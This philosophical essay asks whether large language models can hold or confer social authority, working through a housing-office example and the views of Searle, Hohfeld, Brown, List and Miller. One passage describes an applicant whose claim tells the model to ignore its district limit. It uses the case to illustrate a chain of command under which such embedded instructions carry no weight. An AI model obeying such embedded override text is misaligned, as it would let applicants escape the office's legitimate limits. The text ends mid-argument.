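# Can Large Language Models Hold or Confer Social Authority?

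## Institutional facts, powers and roles

Social authority is recognised standing to change what other people may, must or can do. Registrars who marry couples and officials who grant benefits have it. Whether a large language model could have it or give it to someone else is a question partly for social ontology (the study of what money, marriages and governments are) and partly for the philosophy of law. There are roughly three views. The first is that an AI system can occupy an authorised role in its own right. The second is that only a moral agent can, meaning a being that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does. The third is that authority remains with the person or body that uses the system.

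Suppose a city's housing office handles claims for emergency accommodation from people who have nowhere safe to sleep that night. An officer checks each claim against the city's rules and writes back. If she grants the claim, the applicant can demand a room, the city must pay for one, and a hotel under contract to the city must let the applicant in. If she refuses, the applicant can appeal. If a passer-by typed the same letter word for word, the hotel would owe the applicant nothing, so the wording alone does not produce these effects. If the city then has a language model handle the claims, what would have to be true for the model's letter to have the same effects as the officer's?

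### Searle's account of institutional facts

The usual starting point is the American philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute facts, which hold whether or not there are any institutions, and institutional facts, which exist only because people accept the rules or statuses that create them. For example, it is a brute fact that a banknote is a piece of paper, and an institutional fact that it is worth twenty euros.

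In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle links the two through the idea of a status function, which a person or thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. A pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a banknote can buy things only as long as people collectively accept it as money. Presidents and professors also have status functions. Collective acceptance doesn't require approval. An applicant who despises the housing office still accepts it in this sense when she files her appeal there.

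The rule behind a status function has the form "X counts as Y in context C". A letter with the officer's signature (X) counts as a grant of accommodation (Y) under the city's scheme (C). Searle calls such rules constitutive because they create the activity they govern. Nobody could checkmate anybody without the rules of chess. A regulative rule, such as "drive on the right", governs an activity that people could do without the rule. Constitutive rules can also build on one another. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, a promise of one sort counts as entering a contract, and a contract of one sort counts as getting married. Every institutional fact also depends on others. The housing grant would have no effect without a city, a budget, a currency and a contract with the hotel.

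Searle later loosened the formula in two places. First, people can create a status without an existing rule. If a group keeps saying it had better not decide anything until Sally arrives, it has made Sally its boss, even though nobody had set a rule for becoming the boss. Second, a status can exist without an X. Founders create a corporation without counting any existing building or group of people as one. Likewise, most money exists only as a bank's record of amounts, stored as magnetic traces on a disk. The formula also does not restrict what X may be, and Searle's own wording allows "a person or an object". Its form therefore does not exclude a language model from holding an office, though Searle's separate claim that running a program is not enough for having a mind might.

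Statuses come into being through language. A speech act is something a person does in speaking, such as promising or ordering, and Searle sorts speech acts by how the words relate to the world. A statement is supposed to fit the world as it already is, while an order or a promise is meant to change the world to fit the words. A declaration does both at once. A chair who says "the meeting is adjourned" ends the meeting by representing it as over. Searle claims that declarations, or representations with the same logical structure, create every institutional fact, and that further representations keep these facts in existence. Introducing the president as the president, for example, reinforces the status. Searle gives the same explanation for why the Russian revolutionaries wanted everyone to say "comrade".

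Saying the words is not always enough to perform a speech act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* follows J. L. Austin in distinguishing two ways a speech act can go wrong. In a misfire, the act is not performed. A bystander who declares an ocean liner the *Noam Chomsky* has not named it, because he lacks the authority. In an abuse, the act is performed but falls short of the standard for acts of its kind, as when someone makes a promise with no intention of keeping it. In the housing office example, the passer-by's letter misfires. A letter from an officer who never opened the file is an abuse, but it still grants the applicant her room. Much of the disagreement about machines concerns whether a model's "grant" would resemble a misfire or an abuse.

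The officer's declaration works, then, because someone had already conferred a status on her. A manager appointed her, the council empowered the manager, and a statute empowered the council. The statute ultimately rests only on people's acceptance of the arrangement. Sally's case suggests that a chain of conferral can end in such acceptance without anything having gone wrong.

In Searle's view, the point of institutional facts is power. Status functions carry what he calls deontic powers, which include rights, duties, permissions, authorisations and obligations. The president of the United States, for example, can veto legislation and must deliver a message on the state of the Union. Deontic powers give people who recognise them reasons for action that do not depend on what they want. Searle's example is a lecture he has promised to give. On the morning of the talk he might prefer to stay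 in bed or visit a museum, but his promise is still a reason to get up.

Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, distinguishes obligations from desires as reasons for action. Someone drinks a beer because they want to, but someone who recognises an obligation first sees a reason to act, which can then lead them to want to. Searle concedes that it often doesn't, and that many people recognise an obligation and do nothing about it. He also denies that coordination alone could provide this kind of reason. Apart from avoiding trouble with the police, a driver's only reason to keep right is that everyone else does, whereas a promise binds the person who made it even where most people break theirs.

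At the housing office, the officer's appointment gives her a status, and that status carries the power to grant claims. When she grants a claim, the hotel's night clerk acquires a duty to give the applicant a key. That duty gives him a reason to hand it over even at two in the morning, and even to an applicant he dislikes.

Critics have questioned the first link and the idea of acceptance. *Searle on social ontology*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, objects that norms can arise without a declaration, using an example from the philosopher David Lewis. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents fell into the convention that the original caller would ring back, which newcomers could learn from experience. The example counts against any claim that all social life rests on declarations, but it is a weaker objection to an account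 of offices. Searle does not count driving on the right as an institution in his sense, because it does not generate rights and duties in the way that property does, and he could say the same of ringing back. Sally may have become the boss by habit, but people do not generally become housing officers that way.

In *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations*, Almäng tries to solve a harder problem, raised by another philosopher, Barry Smith. Suppose an expert forger floods Albania with fake dollars. Everyone there treats them as dollars, but they are still forgeries. And if Albanians refuse a genuine dollar because it is slightly damaged, it is still a dollar. Acceptance therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for something to be a dollar. Searle replied that people collectively accept a set of criteria for being a dollar, and the forgeries don't meet them.

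Almäng thinks this is on the right track but too coarse, because the forged note does buy things in Albania and the real one does not. Almäng therefore separates an institutional status, which a thing normally has by meeting accepted general conditions, from an institutional function, which depends on how people treat that particular thing. The status brings an entitlement to the function, but a thing can have either without the other. An impostor whose letters every hotel honours has an officer's function without the status, and a duly appointed officer whose letters the hotels ignore has only the status. Occasionally, how people treat someone is enough to give them a position. Almäng's example is Pinochet, who became president of Chile in 1974 because people widely took him to be president, not because he met any legal condition.

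### Claims, permissions and powers

"Deontic power" is too broad a term for the question of authority. Donohue (2020), in *Social Ontology and Social Normativity*, points out that Searle explains power as the ability to get others to do what one wants, whether or not they want to, and then classes obligations as "negative" powers of the person who has them. Owing money does not give a debtor power over the creditor; if either has a power, it is the creditor. Donohue grants that "deontic powers" would be fine as just a label for all of these statuses. However, the label makes it easy to infer, wrongly, that a system with duties and permissions can therefore bind people.

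Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century, saw that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things, and he developed a more precise vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights lists his four basic elements as the privilege, the claim, the power and the immunity, and compares familiar rights such as private property to molecules made up of them. Each element describes one party's position in relation to another party, who always holds a corresponding position.

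| One party has | Meaning | The other party has | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| a claim | the other owes it to her to do something | a duty | after a grant, the applicant has a claim to a room and the city has a duty to provide one |
| a privilege (permission) | she has no duty to refrain | no claim that she refrain | the applicant may turn the room down, and the city cannot demand that she take it |
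| a power | she can change the other's legal position | a liability | the officer can grant or refuse, and the applicant's position changes accordingly |
| an immunity | the other cannot change her position | a disability | an officer of a neighbouring city cannot cancel the grant |

"Liability" here means exposure to having one's position changed, not blame or debt. A citizen on the jury list is liable to serve, but she has no duty to turn up until a court summons her. Donohue describes claims and permissions as first-order, because they regulate what people do, and powers and immunities as second-order, because they mostly concern how first-order positions are made and unmade. Searle's term "deontic powers" covers both orders, whereas a Hohfeldian power is only second-order.

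Donohue also uses an example to show why a power is more than a permission. Patty employs Matty and can assign him tasks. Before he signed his contract, she was already permitted to tell him what to do, but her orders would not have obliged him to do it. The contract gave her the ability to create obligations for him.

Someone can also have a power without having permission to use it. A landowner who has promised a neighbour never to sell to a certain buyer has no permission, as far as the neighbour is concerned, to make that sale, but may still have the power to transfer the land. Permission and power both differ from the ability to perform the act. A model with access to the housing office's mail system is able to send a grant letter, and city policy may permit it to send one, but neither fact means that the letter grants anything.

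A normative power is the ability to change someone's rights or duties by an act intended or recognised as doing so. Granting, appointing, ordering and promising are all ways of exercising one. A driver who dents a parked car may acquire a duty to pay for the damage, but she has not exercised a normative power over the car's owner, because the duty is only a by-product of her act. The "or" in the definition is awkward when the actor is a machine, because people might recognise a model's letter as a grant although nobody intended one.

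### The banknote and its holder

A community can give a thing a status without giving that thing the powers that come with the status. *What Is an Institution?* (2007), another of Searle's papers, states that, typically, when people assign a status to an object or person X, they accept that a person S, who stands in the appropriate relation to X, has the power to do something. With a banknote, X is the paper and S is its holder. The note has the status of money, and its holder has the power to pay with it. With a housing officer, X and S are the same person, which makes it easy to miss the difference between having a status and having the powers that come with it.

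Searle himself sometimes misses the distinction between what has a status and who holds the resulting power. In his 2015 reply, he writes that "all status functions are deontic powers", which cannot be right if a piece of paper has the status and its holder has the power. The wording in his earlier lecture, that status functions create powers, is safer because it leaves open who gets them.

Rubber stamps, letterheads and entries in the register of grants also have a status. Donohue gives the example of a driving licence, a plastic card that people recognise because it is a useful way of tracking who may drive. The council could pass a resolution naming a language model as the city's approved assessment system, and everyone could accept it, but the model might still have no more authority than the stamp. Whether it does depends on who can do what, and who owes what to whom, once the status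 is in place. The banknote example shows that inferring a model's authority from its official status requires a further argument, though it does not prove that an artefact could never hold authority.

### Authority, role and function

Social authority is recognised standing to exercise normative powers over others within some scope. "Over others" excludes promises, by which people bind themselves. "Within some scope" means that the housing officer can grant a room but not a passport, and outside her remit she has no more authority than anyone else. "Recognised" makes the definition a description of practice. An authority that people accept and obey is a de facto authority, and whether it is also justified, and so legitimate, is a separate question.

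An authorised role is a position whose occupant holds social authority and bears the obligations that go with the position. A new occupant inherits obligations from the previous one. A new housing officer, for example, takes over her predecessor's unfinished files and has to honour the grants already made, although she promised nothing herself. She also acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf another acts. Her principal is the city, which gave her powers by appointing her and can be bound by her use of them. Her signature can commit the city's money.

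An assigned function is a task that a designer or deployer specifies for a system, such as reading a claim, comparing it with the rules and writing a decision. Even a thermostat has one. A system can perform its assigned function well even if nobody accepts it as having any status. Searle's status functions and Almäng's institutional functions are different because both depend on how a community regards the thing in question.

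Searle's 2015 paper is about property, but it bears on the gap between function and role. Hindriks and Guala had tried to reduce constitutive rules to regulative ones. In their simplified model, ownership of land is a pair of strategies, on which each of two parties uses the land if he occupied it first and keeps off if the other did. Searle replied that these instructions contain no right. An owner is not under orders to use her land, and she gets a right to it only when there is some procedure for counting it as hers. If he is correct, no number of instructions to a model, which also have the form "do this", can appoint it to a role. If Hindriks and Guala are correct, the gap is smaller, but the model's own instructions would still not close it, because their account also needs a matching rule for the other party. In the housing case, that means rules for the hotels, the applicants and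 the city treasurer. This leaves open whether a role also demands things that no list of tasks could contain.

### The model in the housing office

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Engineers then usually train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. On its own, it takes in text and produces text. Deployment adds three things. The deployer writes standing instructions that set the task and its limits. Software connects the output to tools, so that it can open a case file, book a room or send a letter. And an institution's staff, contractors and computer systems treat the output as something that calls for a response. The words "your claim is granted" may be identical on a student's laptop and in a housing office, but the institutional facts differ, mostly because the housing office acts on the words.

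The same letter may also reach the applicant under quite different arrangements. In the most cautious one, the model writes a draft for an officer, who reads it and the claim, corrects what she thinks is wrong, and signs. The declaration is hers, and nobody's position changes until she signs. Offices have long used trainees and templates this way. This description fits less well once she is signing four hundred drafts a day.

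The office might next stop having the officer read the letters before they go out. The model then sends each letter over her printed signature as soon as it has written it, and under the city's rules the letter counts as her decision. The model is able to send the letter and has the city's permission to do so, but the power that the letter purports to exercise belongs to the officer. It is not obvious whether she has exercised that power when she does not know that the letter exists.

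A bolder council could resolve that the model itself is now the emergency accommodation officer for the northern district, and that no human officer authorises its letters. If the resolution succeeds, the model is the X that counts as an officer, and it has the power to grant and presumably the duties to decide in time and to give reasons. A sceptic could reply either that the resolution misfires, like the bystander's naming of the ship, or that it confers only the kind of status that a stamp has and leaves the power with the council.

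Finally, the model might appoint or authorise others. For example, on a night with more claims than staff can handle, it might name a hotel manager as a temporary officer with power to grant rooms until morning. It might do this as holder of the office or in the name of a human superior. Either way, the act differs from granting a room because it is meant to give someone a power over third parties, as Patty would if she promoted Matty to manager. If the appointment misfired, then on the face of it every grant the manager made that night also misfired, and the people in those rooms have no claim to be there.

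## The case that an AI system can hold an authorised role

A housing officer's grant takes effect even if she never opened the file, because it depends on her position and not on what she was thinking when she signed. One can therefore argue that if a city can give this effect to letters from an officer who wasn't paying attention, it can do the same for letters from a system that can't pay attention. On this view, when a council appoints a model as emergency accommodation officer, the appointment succeeds, like any other, because the body with the power to fill the post has filled it and people accept the result.

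### Brown's symmetry thesis

Dylan Brown, a philosopher at Duke University, defends a view of this kind. Philosophers who ask whether language models can perform speech acts have mostly asked about assertion, for example whether a model that outputs "it is raining" has told anyone anything. Brown thinks this has drawn attention away from declarations, which a model inside an institution might perform even if it cannot assert anything. He also thinks AI systems already perform a great many declarations. His papers on the subject are unpublished drafts, and only their abstracts are public.

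Under his Human-AI Declaration Symmetry Thesis, an AI speaker performs a declaration only if it can change the same social facts that a human speaker could change in the corresponding institutional setting. If the hotels ignore the model's letters until an officer countersigns them, the model fails this test, because an officer's letter would have secured the room at once.

As worded, the thesis can only rule systems out. "Only if" introduces a necessary condition, and meeting a necessary condition doesn't settle the matter. Someone has a valid driving licence only if she has passed a test, but plenty of people who passed have since lost their licences. To conclude that AI systems do make declarations, Brown needs the converse claim and an observation about the world:

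1. If an AI system's output changes the social facts that a human's words would change from the same position, and does so by representing them as changed, then the system has performed a declaration.
2. Some AI systems produce outputs that do this.
3. Therefore, some AI systems perform declarations.

The case for the first premise is that Searle defines a declaration only by what the words do, which is to make something so by representing it as so. If the officer's letter and the model's letter both do that, with the same consequences for the same hotel, anyone who counts only the officer's letter as a declaration has to explain why, and the explanation would presumably have to be a difference between the speakers.

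Brown considers two explanations of this sort. The first is that a declaration requires an intention or some other robust mental state. Brown denies this, and it is a separate dispute. The second is that declaring is a practice governed by norms, and AI systems are not subject to those norms. This explanation has a parallel in the debate about assertion. According to *AI assertion*, an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. The paper bases the second requirement on the claim that assertion is a social practice with norms. A critic of Brown could say the same about declarations and add that nobody can reprimand a language model, or at least that doing so would be pointless.

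Brown replies that AI systems are subject to the constitutive norms of declaration. That is plausible if it means that the norms determine whether the model's outputs succeed. If a post covers only the northern district, a grant for a claimant outside it is void, whether a person or a model issued it. However, another norm requires an officer to read the file before deciding. Breaking that norm gives her manager a reason to discipline her but doesn't make the grant void. The critic's point concerns norms of this second kind, where someone has to answer for a breach, and showing that the model's letters can be void doesn't address it. Brown could respond that only the norms on validity are constitutive, so being open to discipline is part of being a good officer and not part of making a grant. I think he can respond this way, but it makes "performing a declaration" less of an achievement than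 it first sounds.

Treating humans and models alike can also count against the model. Suppose the office employs a junior who prints letters over the officer's signature and posts them. The junior's work is the last step before the applicant gets her room, but nobody would say that the junior granted the claim. If a model takes over the junior's job, it doesn't grant the claim either. Brown's comparison therefore supports attributing a declaration to the model only where the model is in the officer's position.

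Smit and Buekens (2017), in *How to Do Things Without Words*, argue that declarations create new facts by changing people's incentives, typically because the speaker signals a commitment to act in a way that changes them. The grant letter fits this account because it signals the city's commitment to pay for the room, which gives the hotel a reason to open the door. A letter from a model can have the same effect on the hotel, which supports Brown's claim that the facts change. But the commitment to pay is still the city's, and the model has no money to commit. On this account, it is at least as natural to say that the city made the declaration by means of the model. Smit and Buekens say only that declarations typically work this way, so there may be other cases, but a defender of Brown would have to describe one.

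The first premise may also admit too much. A ticket machine might replace a car park attendant who sold permission to park until six o'clock. Its ticket represents the driver as entitled to stay until six, and thereby entitles her to stay. If changing the same facts from the same position is enough, the machine makes a declaration each time it issues a ticket. Brown could accept this and say that declaring is less impressive than philosophers assumed. But then a machine could make declarations without having anything we would want to call authority. A further condition is needed to explain why the model is an officer and the ticket machine is not.

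### Agential roles

In another draft, Brown rejects two simple answers to the question of when an AI system counts as a member of an organisation. The first is that every machine that contributes to a group's work is a member, which would make the housing office's printers and door sensors members too. The second is that no machine without consciousness can be a member. On that view, an organisation that gradually hands its work over to AI systems ends up with effectively no members, even though it still decides claims and spends money.

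Brown's solution is what he calls an agential role, a position to which a group has given deontic powers to create or alter institutional facts, where the results count as the group's own commitments or decisions. An AI system in this role can be a member of the group even if it has no consciousness, knowledge, intentions or moral capacities, because its work can be functionally equivalent to a human decision-maker's. The account is disjunctive, so a member can be either a person in an institutional role or an AI system in an agential role.

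The account classifies the housing office's equipment fairly well. A door sensor affects who gets in, but nothing it does counts as a decision of the city. A spam filter that deletes a claim by mistake may leave someone on the street, but the city has not refused the claim, because under its rules a deletion isn't a refusal. A model that drafts letters for an officer to sign has no agential role either, however good its drafts are. A model whose letters the city treats as its own final decisions comes closest to having one.

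Whether the model holds a role depends on the word "powers". Brown's definition excludes the officer's rubber stamp because nobody has conferred powers on it. It includes the model only if someone has conferred powers on it, and his opponents dispute whether anyone can. The definition therefore sets out what it would mean for a model to hold a role, and how that would differ from just being useful to the organisation, but it doesn't show that any model could hold one.

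The worry about empty organisations is meant to add some independent support by suggesting that we lose something if we refuse to count the model. I find it less convincing in ordinary cases than the worry about printers. If a city automates every desk in its housing office, the office may have no human staff, but the city still has residents, a mayor and a council that can close the office. Searle's example of the corporation also suggests that an organisation may not need members to exist, since founders can create a corporation without counting any existing group of people as one. The worry becomes serious only if AI systems also take over the supervisory positions. It would then be strange to say that the organisation acts while nobody and nothing in it decides anything.

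A model could also be a member in Brown's sense without being morally capable. He holds elsewhere that a mixed group of humans and AI systems can have moral obligations only if it has morally capable members in the relevant positions, which does not require every member to be morally capable.

### The comparison with corporations

Those who argue that an AI system can hold office can point to cities, companies, universities and states, which already hold powers without having a body or, as far as anyone knows, consciousness. The city, for example, owes the applicant a room, owns the building, employs the officer and can sue the hotel.

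In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List compares organised groups, such as companies, with AI systems. He defines an intentional agent as something that has states that represent how things are, has states that encode how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings to bring about what it wants, based on what it believes. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it is an agent in this sense. List thinks that well-organised companies and sophisticated AI systems are too.

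He argues that talk of a company's goals is more than a figure of speech. Economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and a profit-maximising firm arguably fits the economist's picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property. The argument doesn't apply to every collection of people. Treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent explains nothing, and when workers strike together, the agents are still the individual workers.

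List adds the functionalist idea that agency can run on different kinds of hardware. The hardware is biological in animals, electronic in robots and software, and social in organisations, where it consists of people following procedures. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence. If he is right, the law has dealt with artificial agents for centuries, and a language model is new in what it is made of.

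List notes that corporations could not do their work without the power to own property, employ people, enter contracts and take defaulters to court, and that the law treats them as persons for these purposes. He suggests that some AI systems might one day also need some legal status to do their work, and that we will have to decide whether a business system may enter a valid contract or a medical system may prescribe. He cites a 2017 European Parliament report that recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. That proposal was mainly about liability for damage caused by robots, so it is weak evidence that anyone was ready to give robots authorised roles.

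The power to employ is the most relevant of these because it lets its holder create positions and put people in them. A city is not conscious, yet it can appoint an officer who binds others. Consciousness is therefore not required for holding powers, unless the law is wrong to grant them to cities and companies, which few people would accept.

However, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems to operate in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. An entity is fit if it can make normative judgements about its choices and respond to them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls what it chooses. He thought that existing AI systems might not yet meet these requirements, but that AI systems could in principle. Emergency housing would surely count as high-stakes. But the condition concerns when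 a society ought to let a machine decide, so a city that ignored it might still have made an effective appointment. The model would then have de facto authority, and the objection would be to its legitimacy.

### Corporations have human members

Unlike machines, corporations consist of people. Arguing against List, Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, uses this difference to explain why we can blame a company but not a machine. Suppose someone has secretly implanted in you the beliefs and desires that lead you to harm your neighbour. You do what you want, but you are not responsible, because someone else gave you those desires. Courtenage thinks every artefact is in this position, since its designers fix both its goal and how it pursues that goal.

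Companies have designs too, in the form of charters, policies and reporting lines. But a company's will also depends on the wills of its members, which its founders did not design. For example, its directors may come to care about the environment and rewrite the articles of association accordingly. A machine's developers and users can change it, but it doesn't consist of them. Even a machine that rewrites its own code does so on the basis of its original design. Courtenage allows that a very general design might leave a machine enough freedom to be responsible, but he doesn't say how general it would have to be.

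List accepts that group agents form out of human agents, whereas people typically just design AI systems and set them running. But he thinks there is less reason to suspect that an autonomous AI system's agency is really someone else's than there is with a group agent, because no person's attitudes fix the system's attitudes. Parents do much to shape their children, yet an adult child is a separate agent. List also responds to the suggestion that companies respond to moral reasons only because their members do. He argues that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds, however it does so. A machine would need a different mechanism for responding to moral reasons. List doesn't claim that anyone has built one, so this part of his reply shows at most that machine responsibility is possible.

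A better reply, on the question of office, is that Courtenage's argument is about blame. Suppose a hypnotist gives the housing officer an irresistible urge to grant every claim from anyone called Smith. Once we found out, we wouldn't blame her for the grants. But the Smiths would still have their rooms, and the hotels would have to honour her letters unless someone with the power to set them aside did so. If manipulation can remove her responsibility without removing her power, then showing that a machine's design removes its responsibility doesn't show that it lacks power. The objection would also need the premise that only someone who can answer for using a power can have it, which is what people who reserve office for moral agents believe.

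The human members also matter because a city exercises its powers through people, which this reply doesn't address. Its grants go out because an officer decided to make them, and its contracts bind it because someone signed. The example of corporations therefore shows that something without consciousness can *hold* a power, but not that a power can be *exercised* without a conscious being to exercise it. Brown might answer that an organisation's own rules determine whose signature commits it, and that these rules could just as well mention a model's output. That may be true, but the argument then rests on those rules rather than on the comparison with corporations. In the housing office, the city is the principal and the model would be one of its officers, and we can infer little about whether officers must be conscious from the fact that principals need not be.

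The analogy removes one reason to deny that an AI system can hold an authorised role, the belief that only something with a mind like ours can have powers. The positive case has to come from Brown's agential roles, or from something like them.

### Agency in kinds and degrees

Agency might distinguish an officer from a rubber stamp, if consciousness doesn't. That seems to require deciding whether language models are agents, which philosophers have debated for years with little sign of resolution.

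Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, think it is a mistake to demand a verdict on whether a machine is an agent. They criticise what they call threshold accounts, which draw one sharp line between agents and everything else, usually based on adult human psychology. Such accounts don't fit infants and animals well, and they make it harder to say who did what when a machine is involved. For example, a car's anti-lock brakes adjust the pressure on each wheel faster than any driver could notice. To apportion responsibility for a skid, we need to describe what the braking system did without first deciding whether it has intentions.

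Symons and Abumusab propose that agency comes in kinds and degrees, and they take a minimal version from work on simple organisms. A minimal agent is distinct from its surroundings, is a source of activity in them, and regulates that activity according to some norm. A gliding bird qualifies because it adjusts its wings to hold its course, unlike a cloud, which drifts with the air. They argue that a chatbot in conversation resembles the bird because it is a distinct party to the exchange and shapes what happens next within rules of its own. They also stress that agency varies with the setting. A self-driving car may do well on a motorway but badly in a narrow street when an ambulance needs to pass, because drivers make way differently in Lisbon than in San Francisco, and locals know what to expect.

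In a follow-up, *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, AbuMusab argues that being able to hold a conversation is enough to make a system a social agent. The system has to give relevant and coherent replies, keep this up for a reasonable time when the conversation takes unexpected turns, and succeed at least around 70 per cent of the time. He cites tests of whether a model can tell that someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to babysit" is declining. GPT-4, a model from 2023, got 84 per cent of such cases right, compared with 86 to 92 per cent for people. AbuMusab distinguishes social agency from moral agency, as we do when we treat infants as part of social life without holding them responsible.

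This helps the case for machine office-holders because posts also differ in what they require. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, likewise distinguishes kinds and levels of agency in people and machines. The emergency accommodation officer has to read claims, apply the city's rules, write letters and answer questions. A system might have enough agency for that job while falling far short of an adult human in other respects, and the council could limit the post to what the system does well. The ticket machine would not have enough agency, because it cannot take in an unusual claim or respond to a query, so there would be a principled difference between the two after all. That difference would be one of degree, though, and it is not clear how much agency an office requires.

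But even a high degree of agency doesn't amount to authority. An applicant arguing with the receptionist has more social agency than any chatbot, yet she cannot grant herself a room. Symons and Abumusab concede that chatbots generally have no place in human social hierarchies, and that a chatbot serving as an "assistant" occupies only a fictional position, not equivalent to a human assistant's. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents Without Agency* goes further and disputes the assumption, common in AI research, that agency is purely a property of an individual. Whether or not that is right about agency, authority is clearly not purely a property of an individual, since examining a model alone would not reveal whether it was an officer.

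Someone who thinks an AI system can hold office can accept all of this. A graduate with every skill the post requires isn't a housing officer either until someone appoints her. Chatbots had no real place in the hierarchy in 2024, perhaps only because nobody had given them one. Their lack of a place would count against the council's resolution only if the officer's position requires something that the graduate already has and an appointment can't supply.

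## The case that only a moral agent can hold one

The philosopher Seumas Miller thinks that whoever holds the officer's position must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. He thinks an appointment cannot supply this ability and that robots lack it. In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, Miller (2025) concludes that robots can do useful work inside an institution without holding an institutional role "properly speaking". His examples are mostly military and industrial machines, such as sentry guns, so it isn't obvious how much of his case applies to language models.

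### Joint action and collective goods

Miller starts with people doing something together, such as two men lifting a piano onto a truck. According to his collective end theory, two people act jointly if and only if:

1. each intentionally performs his own action;
2. each performs it if and only if he believes that the other has done his part, is doing it or will do it;
3. each has the same end and acts in order to realise it;
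4. each truly believes that both are doing their parts, and they share this belief;
5. they also share the true belief that conditions 2 and 3 hold.

Miller thinks a "collective end" exists only in the heads of individuals, not in a group mind. It is collective because each has it only if the other does. Suppose two soldiers fire at a drone that either could destroy alone. Both want it destroyed, but each would want that whatever the other did, so it isn't a collective end.

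Larger organisations consist of layers of joint action. In the housing office, one team might assemble the files, another decide the claims and a third find the rooms. Each team's work is a joint action, and together the three make up a larger one, whose purpose is to give people somewhere to sleep.

Joint action is not in itself moral, since burglars act jointly too. Miller therefore defines an organisation as a structure of roles that is in itself neither good nor bad. Institutions, by contrast, are joint enterprises whose collective ends are, or ought to be, collective goods. For example, universities ought to provide knowledge, and the housing industry ought to provide decent homes at a reasonable price. The most important of these goods meet needs such as food and shelter. People are harmed when their needs go unmet, so a community has a moral responsibility to meet them, which it does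 mainly through institutions. The rights and duties of people who work in an institution come partly from the good it ought to provide and partly from moral principles that limit how anyone may pursue that good.

An organisational role is a set of tasks that fits in with other people's tasks. An institutional role also carries rights and duties, many of them moral. Authorised roles are one kind of institutional role, so if a model can't hold any institutional role, it can't hold an authorised one.

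Miller allows that robots might hold simple organisational roles. Two robots could lift a piano together, adjusting to each other as they went, though he calls this a "joint doing" because they have programmed functions, whereas men lifting it would have ends. If the robots did such work regularly in a warehouse, they might hold a role there. A model that sorts incoming claims would presumably hold one too.

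Searle would say that the officer has her duties because people accept a rule that gives them to her, in which case a council could perhaps give them to a model. Miller objects in *Social Institutions*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that many roles aren't like this. A skilled surgeon could transplant hearts in a country that bans transplants, without accreditation and even if nobody there regarded her as a surgeon. Miller thinks that her rights and duties come largely from her patients' needs. But a housing officer, unlike the surgeon, can't grant a room until someone appoints her. Miller may therefore be right about where the officer's duties come from, even if Searle is right that her power comes from people accepting a rule.

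Miller's entry mentions another objection, that many people do their jobs only for the pay and don't have the institution's collective end. He holds that such ends can be implicit or latent. Still, an officer who cares only about her salary remains an officer, so he can require only that occupants of an office be able to act from moral motives, not that they all do.

### Three arguments against robots in office

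Miller's paper contains at least three arguments against robots in institutional roles. Each combines a claim about roles with a claim about machines, and only the claims about machines might depend on what engineers build.

| Argument | Claim about roles | Claim about machines | Roles it would exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An occupant must be subject to institutional authority | People can control robots but have no authority over them | Every role with a superior, whether or not it has moral content |
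| Moral duties | Many institutional duties are also moral duties, which only moral agents can have | Robots are not moral agents | Roles partly defined by moral duties |
| Discretion | An occupant must make moral judgements that no rule settles | Robots can only follow precise rules about non-moral features | Roles that call for such judgements |

Miller limits his conclusions about machines, though not his other claims, to existing and near-future robots, because there is no evidence yet about later ones. He also writes that robots are "constitutively unable" to perform morally significant joint actions. That sounds permanent, but he allows readers who insist to restrict the claim to current and near-future generations.

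### Control and authority

A manager who locks a filing cabinet to keep an officer out is using causal control, which works whatever the officer thinks. If he tells her not to open it, he is exercising authority, which works only if she takes his saying so as a reason. Miller argues that engineers can program a robot or switch it off, but nobody can give it an order in the full sense. If he is right, a model couldn't hold even a humble position, such as keeper of the register of grants, because the keeper also has to take orders from a superior.

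He says little about what makes someone subject to authority. His encyclopedia entry suggests that subordinates obey because they think their superior has a moral right to be obeyed, or because they fear sanctions. Only the first reason is moral. A clerk with no conscience who obeys for fear of losing his job still seems to be under his manager's authority, so this argument may show only that whoever occupies the role must be open to deterrence. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) also emphasise deterrence. They argue that public bureaucracies rely on officials who respond to penalties, and that officials respond partly because they can suffer.

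Language models are a harder case than sentry guns because people steer them largely with words. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that gives each instruction an authority level. When instructions conflict, the company wants its models to follow the letter and spirit of the higher-ranking one. Suppose the office has told the model to limit grants to the northern district, and an applicant from elsewhere writes in her claim that the model should ignore the limit. A model working as intended would keep to the limit, but would drop it if the office gave the same instruction. The effect of the words depends on the standing of the person who gives them, which isn't true of a locked cabinet.

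Miller could reply that OpenAI trained this ranking into the model, and that training is an indirect form of causal control. But the officer's respect for her manager also has causes, in her upbringing and training. The difference, if there is one, is that she can regard the manager as entitled to decide. Nobody has shown that a model can do that, and OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes. The argument may still be sound, but it can no longer rely on the obvious difference between following an instruction and being causally controlled.

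### Institutional duties and moral duties

Miller's second argument fits the housing office well because shelter is on his list of needs. The officer must decide a claim tonight because the applicant would otherwise sleep outside, so deciding it is a moral duty as well as an office rule. If only moral agents can have moral duties, and this duty partly defines the post, a model that isn't a moral agent can't hold the post.

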